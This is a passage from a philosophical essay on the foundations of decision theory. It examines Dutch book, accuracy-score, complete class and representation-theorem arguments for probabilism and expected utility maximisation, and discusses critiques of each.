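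This doesn't explain Christensen's case of someone who has taken a drug that will soon convince them they can fly. They forget nothing, and the bookie needs no special knowledge, but they would be foolish to trust that future belief. More plausibly, any disagreement between present and future credences exposes an agent to these books, but the disagreement is irrational only when the agent has no reason to distrust its future self. The argument against planning to depart from conditionalization therefore still holds in ordinary circumstances, when the agent expects to be sober and well informed.

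### Do arguments over time have force?

Isaac Levi argues that an agent who understands the situation will foresee the later bet and refuse the early ones. The agent above can work out that all three bets together cost it $0.02, so it has good reason to decline the first two. Levi concludes that only arguments about a single time are valid, and that those are valid without qualification.

Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, denies that the two kinds of argument differ in this way. A bookie can exploit a competent agent only if the agent decides on the offers one by one. This applies to simultaneous bets as well as bets over time, since the buyer of the two rain bets could also add up the prices and refuse. He therefore thinks all these arguments show only that an agent that wants to be able to make its decisions separately had better obey the constraints,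 not that the constraints are inherently rational.

Foresight alone doesn't protect the agent as well as Levi suggests. Suppose the bookie offers no early bets, but will offer the agent a $1 bet on S for $0.59 if T turns out to be true. The agent knows it would accept. By its present credences, the bet has an expected loss of 0.2 × $0.09, or $0.018, so it will pay $0.01 now to cancel the offer. It could have kept the cent by refusing every offer. As with the money pumps for agents with foresight, this argument assumes that the agent judges each choice by the outcomes it can still reach.

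The agent can escape by deciding on both offers together and sticking to the decision, which is the unity Rabinowicz has in mind. His conclusion therefore seems better than Levi's. It is also more modest, because he notes that unity can be burdensome, especially over long periods. But an agent willing to accept that burden needn't obey the constraints.

### Guaranteed inaccuracy

Accuracy arguments avoid questions about prices and bookies. They compare credences directly with the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts, squares the distance between each credence and the truth, so a lower score is better. Adding the squares for "rain" and "no rain" gives:

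| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.51 and 0.51 | 0.2401 + 0.2601 = 0.5002 | 0.2601 + 0.2401 = 0.5002 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim about the weather and 0.6 in its negation can know, without looking outside, that 0.5 and 0.5 are closer to the truth. On a graph with a credence on each axis, the pairs that obey the laws of probability form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends represent the two ways the weather could turn out. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it brings the credences closer to both ends. For credences a and b, this lowers the squared-error score by (a + b − 1)²/2, which is 0.02 for 0.6 and 0.6.

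De Finetti knew the result for squared distances, but he treated the score as a penalty the agent would suffer, so his version was still about avoiding losses. In 1998 James Joyce turned it into an argument about belief. He set out conditions that he thought any reasonable measure of accuracy must meet, and argued that for any credences that violate the laws, some alternative is more accurate in every possible world. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce accepts that some of those conditions lacked good support and were stronger than necessary, and that he hadn't adequately shown that credences that obey the laws avoid this defect.

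Later theorems replaced his conditions with a more general one, strict propriety. A score is strictly proper if any agent whose credences obey the laws expects its own credences to score better than any others. Suppose a score is strictly proper, continuous and a sum of scores for individual claims. Predd and colleagues proved that for any set of credences that violates the laws, there is then a set that obeys them and scores better whatever happens. Pruss reports that mathematicians have since proved this without requiring the score to be a sum, replacing an earlier, flawed proof.

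Strict propriety also ensures that if credences obey the laws of probability, no alternative scores better in every state. Such an alternative would also have a better expected score by the original credences, which strict propriety rules out. The accuracy argument therefore has a converse, as the Dutch book argument does.

### Why square the distance?

The result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up plain distances instead of squares, 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and 0.5 and 0.5 also score 1, so neither pair is better. With more than two possibilities, inconsistent credences can even score better than consistent ones. In Joyce's example, someone has a credence of 5/6, for each face of a fair die, that it won't come up. Whichever face comes up, five of the credences miss by 1/6 and one misses by 5/6, for a total of 5/3. Someone certain that none of the faces will come up has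 a total distance of only 1. With squares, the consistent credences score better, with 5/6 against 1.

Joyce uses such cases to argue for strict propriety. If inaccuracy were measured by plain distance from the truth, an agent with a credence of 0.8 in rain would expect a credence of 1 to be the least inaccurate. It would then have a reason to change its mind without new evidence, and would find it hard to rely on its present credence when making estimates. Among scores that raise the distance to a fixed power, only squaring it avoids this problem. Logarithmic and spherical scores are also strictly proper, so the argument doesn't depend on the Brier score.

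Strict propriety assumes that the agent judges scores by their probability-weighted average, which is expected utility reasoning applied to accuracy. If the rank-dependent chooser applied its attitude to risk to accuracy as well as to prizes, it would weight the better score by the square of its probability. With a credence of 0.8 in rain, it would then rate a credence of 0.64 above 0.8 under the Brier score. The argument for using squares therefore depends on expected utility reasoning, although the comparison between 0.6 and 0.5 doesn't.

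Pruss raises a further difficulty. Suppose a non-probabilist thinks some credences that violate the laws are rational, and ranks options by a rule like the one described above. Joyce's reason for strict propriety applies here too, because someone with rational credences shouldn't prefer to replace them. But by the theorem, certain other credences score better in every state, so any sensible rule would rank them higher. The non-probabilist must therefore reject one of the theorem's conditions, and has as much reason to do so as the probabilist has to require it.

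Someone with credences of 0.25 in heads and 0.25 in tails has a Brier score of 0.625 however the coin lands, against 0.50 for credences of one half. A non-probabilist who thinks these credences can be rational must deny that the Brier score measures accuracy correctly. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, but not much. This seems fair, because squared distance and plain distance are both natural measures, and the main reason for choosing the square is a condition designed to protect credences that obey the laws of probability.

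### Infinitely many claims

Both arguments change when there are infinitely many possibilities. For example, a lottery might have a ticket for every whole number, with no reason to think any ticket likelier to win than another. Some ticket is certain to win, but an agent who treats the tickets equally must have a credence of zero in each, because the same positive credence in every ticket would add up to more than 1.

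These credences obey the three laws above but violate countable additivity, which extends the third law to infinite lists. A bookie who can make infinitely many bets can make a Dutch book against the agent. The agent sells a $1 bet on each ticket for nothing and must then pay $1 whichever ticket wins. No one could place all these bets, so the loss is theoretical. De Finetti and Savage denied that rationality requires countable additivity, and the lottery credences seem reasonable.

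Infinite books can also guarantee a loss for agents who have done nothing obviously wrong. The philosopher Vann McGee showed that if utilities have no upper limit, an agent that spreads its credence over infinitely many possibilities can face an endless series of bets that each have a positive expected value but together guarantee a loss. It is hard to believe that consistency requires an agent to rule out all but finitely many possibilities, so an infinite book is weaker evidence of a fault in the agent's beliefs.

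The theorem of Predd and colleagues covers only finitely many possibilities, and the Brier score gives a different verdict on the infinite lottery. Credences of zero in every ticket have a score of 1 whichever ticket wins. Suppose we replace them with credences c₁, c₂ and so on. If ticket n wins, the score is

1 − 2cₙ + (c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …).

Alternative credences would beat the original ones whatever happens only if 2cₙ exceeded the sum in brackets for every n. If that sum is finite, cₙ must shrink towards zero, so the condition fails for tickets far enough down the list. If the sum is infinite, so is the score. No alternative is therefore more accurate in every case, so the squared score doesn't rule out credences that an infinite book of bets would.

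### What the chooser pays for a coin toss

The rank-dependent chooser has a credence of one half in heads and one half in tails, so neither argument counts against its credences. To see how it chooses, suppose its utility is proportional to the money at stake. If it pays x for a bet that pays one unit if the coin lands heads, it ends up with −x or 1 − x, which it values at −x + 0.25, so it pays at most 0.25. If it sells the bet for y, it ends up with y − 1 or y, which it values at y − 0.75, so it asks for at least 0.75.

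These prices don't meet the theorem's assumption that the agent will buy or sell at a single price. The chooser also can't be led into a sure loss by accepting bets one at a time, if it judges each bet separately. Squaring a probability never makes it larger, so the chooser's value for a bet is never higher than the bet's expected value. Any bet it accepts therefore has an expected value of at least zero. So does any finite collection of accepted bets, which means the collection can't lose in every state, because its expected value would then be negative.

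This doesn't contradict the money pump for independence, in which the chooser pays a fee to prevent a later offer. The fee has negative value by itself, and the chooser pays it only because it expects that it would otherwise make a choice it now dislikes. A bookie who offers only separate bets can't exploit that expectation.

Yet the chooser doesn't maximise expected utility. It refuses to pay 0.40 for the bet on heads, although the bet has an expected value of 0.50. It would even refuse a package of two such bets on separate tosses, at 0.40 each. The possible results are −0.80, 0.20 and 1.20, and the chooser values the package at −0.80 + (3/4)² + (1/4)² = −0.175. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities and credences would buy both bets. The laws of probability thus constrain the chooser's credences, but not how much weight it gives them in light of its attitude to risk.

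## The complete class theorem: policies beaten in every state

The accuracy argument compares credences by how well they would score in each possible state. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald did the same for policies, which are rules for what to do after each observation. Roughly, he proved that any policy that no other policy beats in every state maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The agent doesn't have to start with these probabilities, which seem to follow from dominance alone.

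### Policies and their expected losses

The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* give an example with two urns. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. The agent sees one ball and guesses which urn it came from. The loss from a wrong guess is 10 if the ball came from urn 1 and 6 if it came from urn 2.

With two possible guesses for each of three colours, there are eight policies. One is to guess urn 1 if the ball is green and urn 2 otherwise. If the ball came from urn 1, this policy is wrong 30% of the time, for an expected loss of 3. If it came from urn 2, the policy is wrong 20% of the time, for an expected loss of 1.2.

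| Guess urn 1 if the ball is | Expected loss if urn 1 | Expected loss if urn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| never | 10 | 0 |
| green | 3 | 1.2 |
| blue | 8 | 2.4 |
| red | 9 | 2.4 |
| red or blue | 7 | 4.8 |
| red or green | 2 | 3.6 |
| blue or green | 1 | 3.6 |
| any colour | 0 | 6 |

Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, applies statewise dominance to these expected losses, so one policy dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A policy is admissible if no available policy dominates it. Here, guessing urn 1 only on green dominates "blue", "red" and "red or blue", while "blue or green" dominates "red or green". The other four policies are admissible.

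Each admissible policy is also the best one for some prior, which is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the states before it observes anything. Let p be the prior probability of urn 1. When p is below about 0.15, always guessing urn 2 has the lowest average loss. Guessing urn 1 only on green is best when p is between about 0.15 and 0.55, guessing urn 1 on blue or green is best between about 0.55 and 0.71, and always guessing urn 1 is best above that. No value of p makes a dominated policy best.

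### The theorem

Rougier states the theorem for finitely many states and actions. In this version, a policy is admissible if and only if it is best for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. The available policies include randomised ones, which choose between other policies by chance. The theorem is named after a complete class, which is a set of policies such that every policy outside it is dominated by one inside it. Wald (1947) showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for any policy that is best for no prior, there is another policy that is best for some prior and does at least as well in every state.

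One direction is easy to prove. Suppose a policy has the highest expected utility under a prior that gives every state a positive probability. A policy that dominated it would do better in some state and worse in none, so it would have a higher expected utility, which is impossible.

This proof fails if the prior gives some state a probability of zero. An agent certain of state 1 is indifferent between a policy that yields utilities of 10 and 0 in the two states and one that yields 10 and −1. Both are best for its prior, but the first dominates the second. If we allow such priors, every admissible policy is still best for some prior, but a policy that is best for some prior may not be admissible.

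### When only a coin flip does better

The other direction depends on randomised policies. Consider three policies with no observations, measured in utility, so that higher numbers are better.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 10 |
| c | 4 | 4 |

Neither a nor b dominates c. Yet no prior makes c best, because the expected utilities of a and b are 10p and 10(1 − p), and at least one of these is 5 or more. A fair coin flip between a and b dominates c, because its expected utility is 5 in both states. Any other mix that chooses a with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 also dominates c.

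A graph shows why this always works. Suppose we plot each policy with its utility in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its utility in state 2 on the vertical axis. Policies a, b and c are the corners of a triangle, and randomising among them can reach any point in it. A point dominates another if it is directly above it, directly to its right, or both above and to the right. Some points on the edge between a and b dominate c, but no point in the triangle dominates a point on that edge.

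The proof for two states then runs as follows:

1. Take an admissible policy. The region above and to the right of it contains no other achievable point.
2. This region and the set of achievable points are both convex, which means that each contains the straight line between any two of its points. We can therefore draw a line through the policy with the achievable points on one side and the region on the other.
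3. Write the line as w₁x + w₂y = k, with the region on the side where the sum is larger. Neither weight can be negative, since the region extends upwards and to the right without limit. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. The weights are now a prior. No achievable point gives w₁x + w₂y a value above k, so the policy maximises expected utility for that prior.

For the fair coin flip at (5, 5), the only such line runs along the edge from a to b, and it corresponds to a prior of one half for each state. At a, there is a line for every value of p from 1/2 to 1, so admissibility doesn't generally determine a single prior. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

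### Priors that rule out a state

One of the lines through a is vertical, and its prior gives state 2 probability zero. With finitely many actions, we can avoid such priors because the achievable set has straight edges and finitely many corners, so we can tilt the line slightly without cutting into the set.

If the set has a curved edge, there may be no room to tilt the line. A commenter on the forum post *Complete Class* gives an example in which an agent reports a credence that a coin will land heads and receives a squared-error score. Reporting 0 is admissible, because every other report does worse if the coin lands tails. But under a prior that gives heads a positive probability q, the best report in expectation is q, so 0 is best only under a prior that rules out heads.

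Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, solve the same geometrical problem for groups of people. Each point shows how well off each person is, and the weights apply to people instead of states. They prove that a point in a closed convex set is undominated exactly when it remains after a series of rounds, each of which keeps only the points with the highest weighted sum among those left. Early rounds may give some people zero weight, but the last must give everyone a positive weight. If we apply this to states, an agent that is certain of tails would first choose the policies that do best on tails, then break ties with a prior that gives heads a positive probability.

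Another approach is to accept approximations. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that every undominated point of a closed, bounded convex set is the limit of points that are each best for some positive weights. For example, a report of 0 is the limit of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, each of which is best for a prior that gives heads some chance. But Che and colleagues point out that with three or more people, such a limit can itself be dominated.

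### Infinitely many states

When a state can be any point on a continuous scale, admissible policies are generally not best for any ordinary prior, although under some conditions they are limits of policies that are each best for such a prior, according to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016). The statistician Charles Stein showed that such a limit can also be inadmissible. In his example, several unknown averages are estimated at once from noisy measurements. The obvious method estimates each average by its own measurement, but if there are at least three averages, another method has a lower expected squared error whatever the true averages are. Rougier notes that applied statisticians still mostly use maximum likelihood, a general method that gives the obvious estimates here.

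Even approximation can fail when there are infinitely many dimensions. *ABB theorems* (Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina, 2024) constructs a convex set with an undominated point that has no points supported by positive weights near it.

Allowing infinitely small probabilities restores the match. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) shows that if the available policies form a convex set, each admissible policy is best for some prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitely small, probability. For example, if the probability of heads is infinitely small, reporting 0 is better than reporting any other real number.

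Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, instead drop countable additivity, the condition that the infinite lottery with equal tickets violates, and allow priors and randomised policies that are only finitely additive. They prove that if there is a limit to how low losses can go, every admissible policy is best for some prior, and every inadmissible policy is dominated by an admissible one. They make no other assumption about the loss function, the actions or the states.

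To show why randomising needs the same freedom, they give the example of a forecaster who receives an extra penalty for being on the wrong side of 1/2. Some randomised forecasts get better as they move closer to 1/2, but the penalty jumps at 1/2 itself. With ordinary randomising, each of these forecasts is beaten only by others that are beaten in turn. A finitely additive device can produce a number that is certain to be above 1/2 and certain to be within any given positive distance of it, which supplies the limit these forecasts lack.

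Schervish and colleagues also show that if a policy has bounded losses and isn't best for any prior, including priors that give some states zero probability, then another policy beats it by at least some fixed amount in every state. Policy c is one such policy, and the fair coin flip beats it by 1 in both states. The policy that yields 10 and −1 is best for an agent certain of state 1, so no policy can beat it in both states. Some finitely additive priors have no best policy, because the agent can get as close as it likes to the lowest possible loss but never reach it.

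### What the coin flip assumes

The coin flip beats c only if its value in each state is its expected utility of 5, but anyone who flips the coin receives either 10 or nothing.

Suppose the rank-dependent chooser has these utilities and thinks that the two states are equally likely. It values a and b at 10 × (1/2)², or 2.5 each. It also values the coin flip at 2.5, since that too gives an even chance of 10, and it values c at 4. Even if the chooser knew which state it was in, it would still prefer c to the coin flip, because it would still be comparing a certain 4 with an even chance of 10 or nothing. It therefore doesn't accept that the coin flip beats c in either state.

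By Wald's definition, c is inadmissible, but that definition already uses expected utility to value known chances. The chooser accepts statewise dominance, so it would give up c for a policy that actually yielded 5 in each state. It disagrees about what the coin flip is worth, and the theorem assumes that value without arguing for it.

The standard set-up also assumes probabilities for the observations, such as the 70% chance of a green ball from urn 1. This assumption is easier to avoid, because we can describe the states more finely, so that each one specifies both the urn and the colour of the ball. The probabilities of the observations are then all 0 or 1, and the only chances left are those of the randomising device.

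### Demski's case for the theorem

In *Complete Class*, the researcher Abram Demski argues that the theorem is a better foundation for decision theory than Dutch books and money pumps. Those arguments depend on hypothetical traders, and he sees no purely practical reason for an agent to arrange its actual decisions around them. By contrast, an agent with an inadmissible policy could do better in the problem it actually faces, so we can criticise the agent by helping it improve instead of by exploiting it.

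This is an advantage, though knowing that a policy is inadmissible doesn't always help. Rougier points out that an admissible policy needn't dominate an inadmissible one. Someone who swaps c for a because a is admissible will get nothing in state 2. To be certain of improving on c, they have to find the right mixture.

Demski recognises that valuing randomised policies by their expectation is a large assumption, and he sketches a way to do without it. He puts the coin flips inside the states and claims that independence then follows from admissibility. In the example, there would be four states:

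| Policy | State 1, heads | State 1, tails | State 2, heads | State 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a on heads, b on tails | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

But the coin flip no longer dominates c, because it does worse in two of the four states. The chooser never prefers a statewise dominated option, however finely we divide the states, and it still violates independence. So admissibility can't imply independence without another premise. Demski also plans to use a theorem by Marcus Pivato about preferences that ignore whatever two options have in common. That condition would supply the premise, but it is close to Savage's P2, which the chooser violates.

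Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. An agent that can't compare an apple with an orange has no single scale on which to plot them, so we can't draw the graph. The theorem therefore can't show that agents with preferential gaps will follow dominated policies. Demski's sketch doesn't answer this objection, because it is meant to remove the independence and continuity axioms but keeps completeness and transitivity.

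A commenter on Demski's post raises the further doubt that the prior may only rationalise a choice the agent made in some other way, and Demski largely accepts this. In the urn example, a cautious agent might ignore priors and minimise its expected loss in the worse of the two states. It would then guess urn 1 on green, urn 2 on red, and urn 1 on blue with a probability of 9/22. Its expected loss is about 2.18 in both states, and this policy is best for a prior of 6/11 on urn 1. But if a wrong guess about urn 2 cost 10 instead of 6, the same method would give a policy that is best only for a prior of 2/3. The evidence about the urns hasn't changed, so 6/11 and 2/3 can't both be the agent's credence.

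A defender of the theorem can partly answer this doubt. Suppose the agent must make both guesses about the same ball, and the losses add up. If it solves each problem separately, its total expected loss is about 4.85 in each state. When the ball is blue, it could instead always guess urn 2 in the problem with the higher stakes and guess urn 1 with probability 0.6 in the other. Its total expected loss would then be 4.80 if the ball came from urn 1 and 4.64 if it came from urn 2. Admissibility thus requires all of an agent's decisions, taken together, to fit a single prior, even if the agent never consults one.

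The requirement applies only to agents that already have numerical utilities and value gambles with known probabilities by their expected utility. For these agents, the theorem extends expected utility reasoning to states whose probabilities are not given. It derives a prior from admissibility but does not derive the rest of expected utility theory.

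## Representation theorems and the dispute over coherence theorems

Wald's theorem takes an agent's utilities as given and finds a prior, whereas representation theorems start with preferences alone. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain axioms, we can describe the agent as maximising a stated quantity, usually expected utility. Many philosophers have treated these theorems as the foundation of decision theory, and some writers on artificial intelligence have cited them as evidence that any sufficiently capable agent will maximise expected utility.

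### How von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof works

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the agent prefers the best to the worst. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. Compare mixtures of the best and worst outcomes. By independence, the agent prefers whichever mixture gives a higher chance of the best outcome.
2. Calibrate every other outcome x against these mixtures. By completeness, the agent can rank x against each of them. By continuity, its preference doesn't jump from one side to the other as the chance of the best outcome rises, so it is indifferent between x and exactly one mixture. The chance of the best outcome in that mixture is x's utility.
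3. Take any prospect and replace each of its outcomes with the matching mixture. Independence, together with the other axioms, implies that the agent is indifferent to each replacement.
4. The prospect now contains only the best and worst outcomes. Its overall chance of the best outcome is p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ), which is the original prospect's expected utility. By step 1 and transitivity, the agent prefers prospects with higher expected utility.

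For the traveller who is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam), an even chance of Cardiff or Bangkok is as good as a 7/8 chance of Cardiff. The traveller must therefore prefer the even chance of Cardiff or Bangkok to a 0.8 chance of Cardiff.

The rank-dependent chooser gets through the first two steps. It is indifferent between $1 million and a 0.707 chance of $5 million, because 2 × 0.707² is about 1. But it fails at step 3. If we replace the $1 million in option B with this mixture, the overall chance of $5 million becomes 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.707, or about 0.729. The chooser values the new option at 1.06 but B at only 0.9901. Calibration gives each outcome a number, but averaging those numbers doesn't predict what the chooser will do, because the chooser takes A even though the average is higher for B.

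### Credences from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. In 1954 Savage published a theorem that derives them, as well as utilities, from the agent's preferences. If an agent would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a coin lands heads, Savage takes the agent to consider rain more probable than heads. One of his axioms requires the agent to have the same preference between the two bets for any desirable prize.

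Another axiom makes these comparisons precise by requiring that we can divide the possible states into events as improbable as we like. For example, the states might include the outcomes of a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on tickets 1–60, but would rather bet on tickets 1–61 than on rain, its credence in rain is between 0.60 and 0.61. More tickets narrow the range. If the preferences satisfy all the axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, along with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

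This method works only if a prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose a traveller has a credence of 1/3 in a rail strike, and money would be worth twice as much to her during a strike because she would need a hotel. She is indifferent between winning $100 if there is a strike and winning it if there isn't, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Savage's method would therefore give her a credence of 1/2 in a strike. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems can't correctly represent people like her.

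Savage also needs preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including some that no one could carry out, such as an act that yields a picnic in the sun in states where it rains all day. Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoided this in the 1960s by applying both credence and preference to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If X and Y can't both be true, then

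des(X or Y) = [P(X)des(X) + P(Y)des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The agent no longer needs to rank impossible acts, but its preferences usually fix its credences less precisely. Suppose X and Y are the only possibilities. If they have credences of 0.5 each and desirabilities of 1 and 0, "X or Y" has a desirability of 0.5. It also has a desirability of 0.5 if the credences are 0.625 and 0.375 and the desirabilities are 0.8 and 0, so the ranking is the same in both cases. Bolker's axioms allow more than one set of credences to fit the same preferences unless desirabilities have no upper or lower limit.

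Jeffrey's formula evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for, so it favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Joyce (1999) describes the lack of an adequate representation theorem as the main weakness in the foundations of causal decision theory, and supplies such a theorem. It takes probability and preference under a supposition as basic. Since causal and evidential decision theory both have representation theorems, having one can't settle the dispute between them.

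### Which axioms need defending

These theorems imply only that an agent with no representation violates some axiom, so we still need a separate argument for that axiom, such as a money pump or an appeal to dominance. Expected utility theory is not special in having a representation theorem, because researchers have proved them for rival theories too. Meacham and Weisberg mention one that Peter Wakker and the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1993.

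Some axioms, such as transitivity, independence and Savage's P2, look like consistency conditions because they forbid certain combinations of preferences. Savage's requirement that states be endlessly divisible instead helps to prove that there is a single probability function. Someone who can distinguish only six states of the world violates this requirement but may still maximise expected utility, and no one would call them irrational for violating it.

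Completeness is harder to classify. Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange lacks a preference, but doesn't obviously have preferences that conflict. In this respect it resembles the requirement of divisible states. But completeness is more than a convenience for the proof, because a utility function gives every option a number, and any two numbers can be compared. Weatherson (1999), in *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, reports that even Patrick Maher, a leading defender of representation theorems, doesn't find completeness plausible. Without it, Maher's argument leads to sets of probability functions instead of a single one.

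People often call continuity technical too. The 2009 forum post *Money pumping* does so, and one reader argues in the comments that the axiom only rules out using one goal to break ties in another. Another comment adds that a continuous theory can usually approximate a discontinuous one so closely that they agree in almost all circumstances. For example, someone who puts safety before money will usually choose like someone who gives safety an enormous but finite weight, but they will disagree when the difference in safety is small enough and the sum of money large enough. Continuity therefore excludes a substantive view about what matters, and mathematical convenience is not an argument against that view.

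### Being describable as a maximiser

Even if rational preferences satisfy all the axioms, the theorem establishes only that we can represent a rational agent as maximising expected utility. The agent may not actually be doing so. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can similarly represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic.

They give a more detailed example about Sherlock Holmes. He starts out as an expected utility maximiser. After a blow to the head, he acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same credences and utilities as before the blow, though he no longer has them.

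People can also satisfy the axioms without doing what they should do according to expected utility theory. If someone's credences and utilities favour drinking a glass of whisky, the theory implies that they should drink it. But they could pour it down the sink and still satisfy the axioms, as long as their preferences match those of some possible expected utility maximiser who disapproves of drinking.

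To close the gap, we have to assume that the credences and utilities the theorem finds are the agent's own. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, calls this assumption Representation Accuracy. Meacham and Weisberg argue that it fails whether we treat it as a psychological claim or as a definition. As a psychological claim, it lacks evidence, because real people don't satisfy the axioms and we don't know what the minds of people who did would be like. As a definition, it makes the resulting norms trivial, because agents that satisfy the axioms automatically maximise expected utility, and agents that don't satisfy them have no "credences" in the defined sense for the norms to apply to.

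One could settle for the weaker conclusion that rational agents choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem is then irrelevant, since this conclusion only repeats that preferences should satisfy the axioms. That seems too dismissive, because someone could find each axiom reasonable without realising that together they rule out the usual Allais answers. Still, the theorem can only clarify what accepting the axioms commits someone to, and the support for that commitment has to come from the arguments for the axioms.

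The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that even the probabilities partly depend on how we describe the agent. The same preferences fit credences that violate the laws of probability, if we don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility. For example, suppose an agent has credences of 1/4 in heads, 1/4 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". If it weights utilities by the square roots of its credences, it will make the same choices as an expected utility maximiser with credences of 1/2, 1/2 and 1.

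Zynda concludes that representation theorems don't support probabilism on their own. We could supplement them by no longer treating numerical credences as real features of the mind, or by arguing for the usual description for other reasons, such as its simplicity. Simplicity is a reasonable basis for choosing a description, but it is much less clear why it would make the other set of credences irrational.

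### Are preferences the right place to start?

Ramsey tried to avoid this problem by defining degrees of belief through their role in action. Christensen objects that credences do much more than guide choices. An athlete may perform badly because he doubts he will succeed, and someone in a dark house becomes more frightened as she grows more confident that there is an intruder. Patients often improve because they are confident they have taken an effective drug. If we define a credence as a disposition to prefer certain bets, it is mysterious why that disposition should accompany fear or recovery.

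He extends his earlier point about agents with beliefs but no preferences by imagining a person who gradually stops caring about anything but keeps some beliefs. An argument based only on preferences seems to be the wrong starting point for such a person.

Christensen keeps representation theorems but replaces Representation Accuracy with a norm he calls Informed Preference, under which an ideally rational agent would rather have a prize depend on B than on A exactly when it thinks B more probable. On this view, people's beliefs and preferences can fail to match, but the mismatch is a fault. He thinks even people who have never heard of expected utility will find the norm appealing.

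Meacham and Weisberg reply that the repaired argument is invalid and depends on an ambiguity in the usual statement of the theorems. A theorem may single out one probability function without singling out one set of credences. Squaring every credence preserves their order, so the agent with credences of 1/4 in heads and 1/4 in tails can satisfy Informed Preference too. The norm determines which claims the agent is more confident of, but we need a further premise to determine the numerical credences.

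Easwaran (2014) likewise points out that a representation theorem does not guarantee that the probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran takes dominance as the most basic requirement on preferences and uses it to justify a theory that starts with probabilities and utilities instead of deriving them from preferences.

### Maher's case against Dutch books

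One of Maher's two main reasons for preferring representation theorems to Dutch books is that extra money is usually worth less the more one has. Maher thinks every currency has this problem, but a representation theorem doesn't need a currency because it derives the utilities from the preferences.

The other concerns Christensen's argument that credences sanction bets as fair, which assumes that bets fair individually are also fair together. Maher points out that someone who rejects the additive law for credences can also reject this assumption. Christensen replies that, at least for his simple agents, people can find the assumption plausible without having any view about whether credences are additive.

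In *Betting on Theories* (1993), Maher instead bases his case on axioms about preferences. He treats credences and utilities as essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences. On this view, if expected utility fits the preferences perfectly, the interpretation is correct, and no further question remains about whether the person really has those credences.

Weatherson thinks Maher's objection about money is weak, because Savage had long ago suggested using lottery tickets as the currency. Each extra ticket for a fixed prize can add the same value even when each extra dollar doesn't. For the rank-dependent chooser, though, each extra ticket is worth more than the last, so lottery tickets solve the problem only for agents that already treat known chances as expected utility theory requires.

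Weatherson also doubts Maher's assumption that people prefer bets on whatever they are more confident of. Weatherson is more confident that Lee Harvey Oswald killed Kennedy than that the Yankees will win the next World Series, but he would rather bet on the Yankees, because the bet on Oswald may never be settled. Maher had tried to answer such worries by asking biologists to bet on evolution, on the assumption that extraterrestrials had been watching the Earth and would decide who won, and they did. But as Weatherson says, that assumption makes the claim verifiable, so the example doesn't explain how to measure credences in claims that aren't.

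His main criticism is that Maher's argument for independence begs the question too. Some opponents of probabilism follow the Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows low credences in both a claim and its negation when there is little evidence for either. Suppose an urn contains 30 yellow balls and 60 others that are red or black in unknown proportions. On this theory, someone may have these credences:

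| The ball is | Credence |
|---|---|
| Red | 0 |
| Black | 0 |
| Yellow | 1/3 |
| Red or black | 2/3 |
| Yellow or black | 1/3 |

This person prefers a £1 bet on yellow to one on red, but prefers a bet on "red or black" to one on "yellow or black". Adding black to both bets reverses the preference, which violates independence.

Maher presents the bets in stages. If the ball is black, the person gets nothing in one version and £1 in the other. If it isn't black, they choose red or yellow and win if the ball is that colour, but they must say in advance which they would choose. Maher says they should give the same answer in both versions, since the choice is identical. He then assumes that presenting the bets in stages doesn't change their value.

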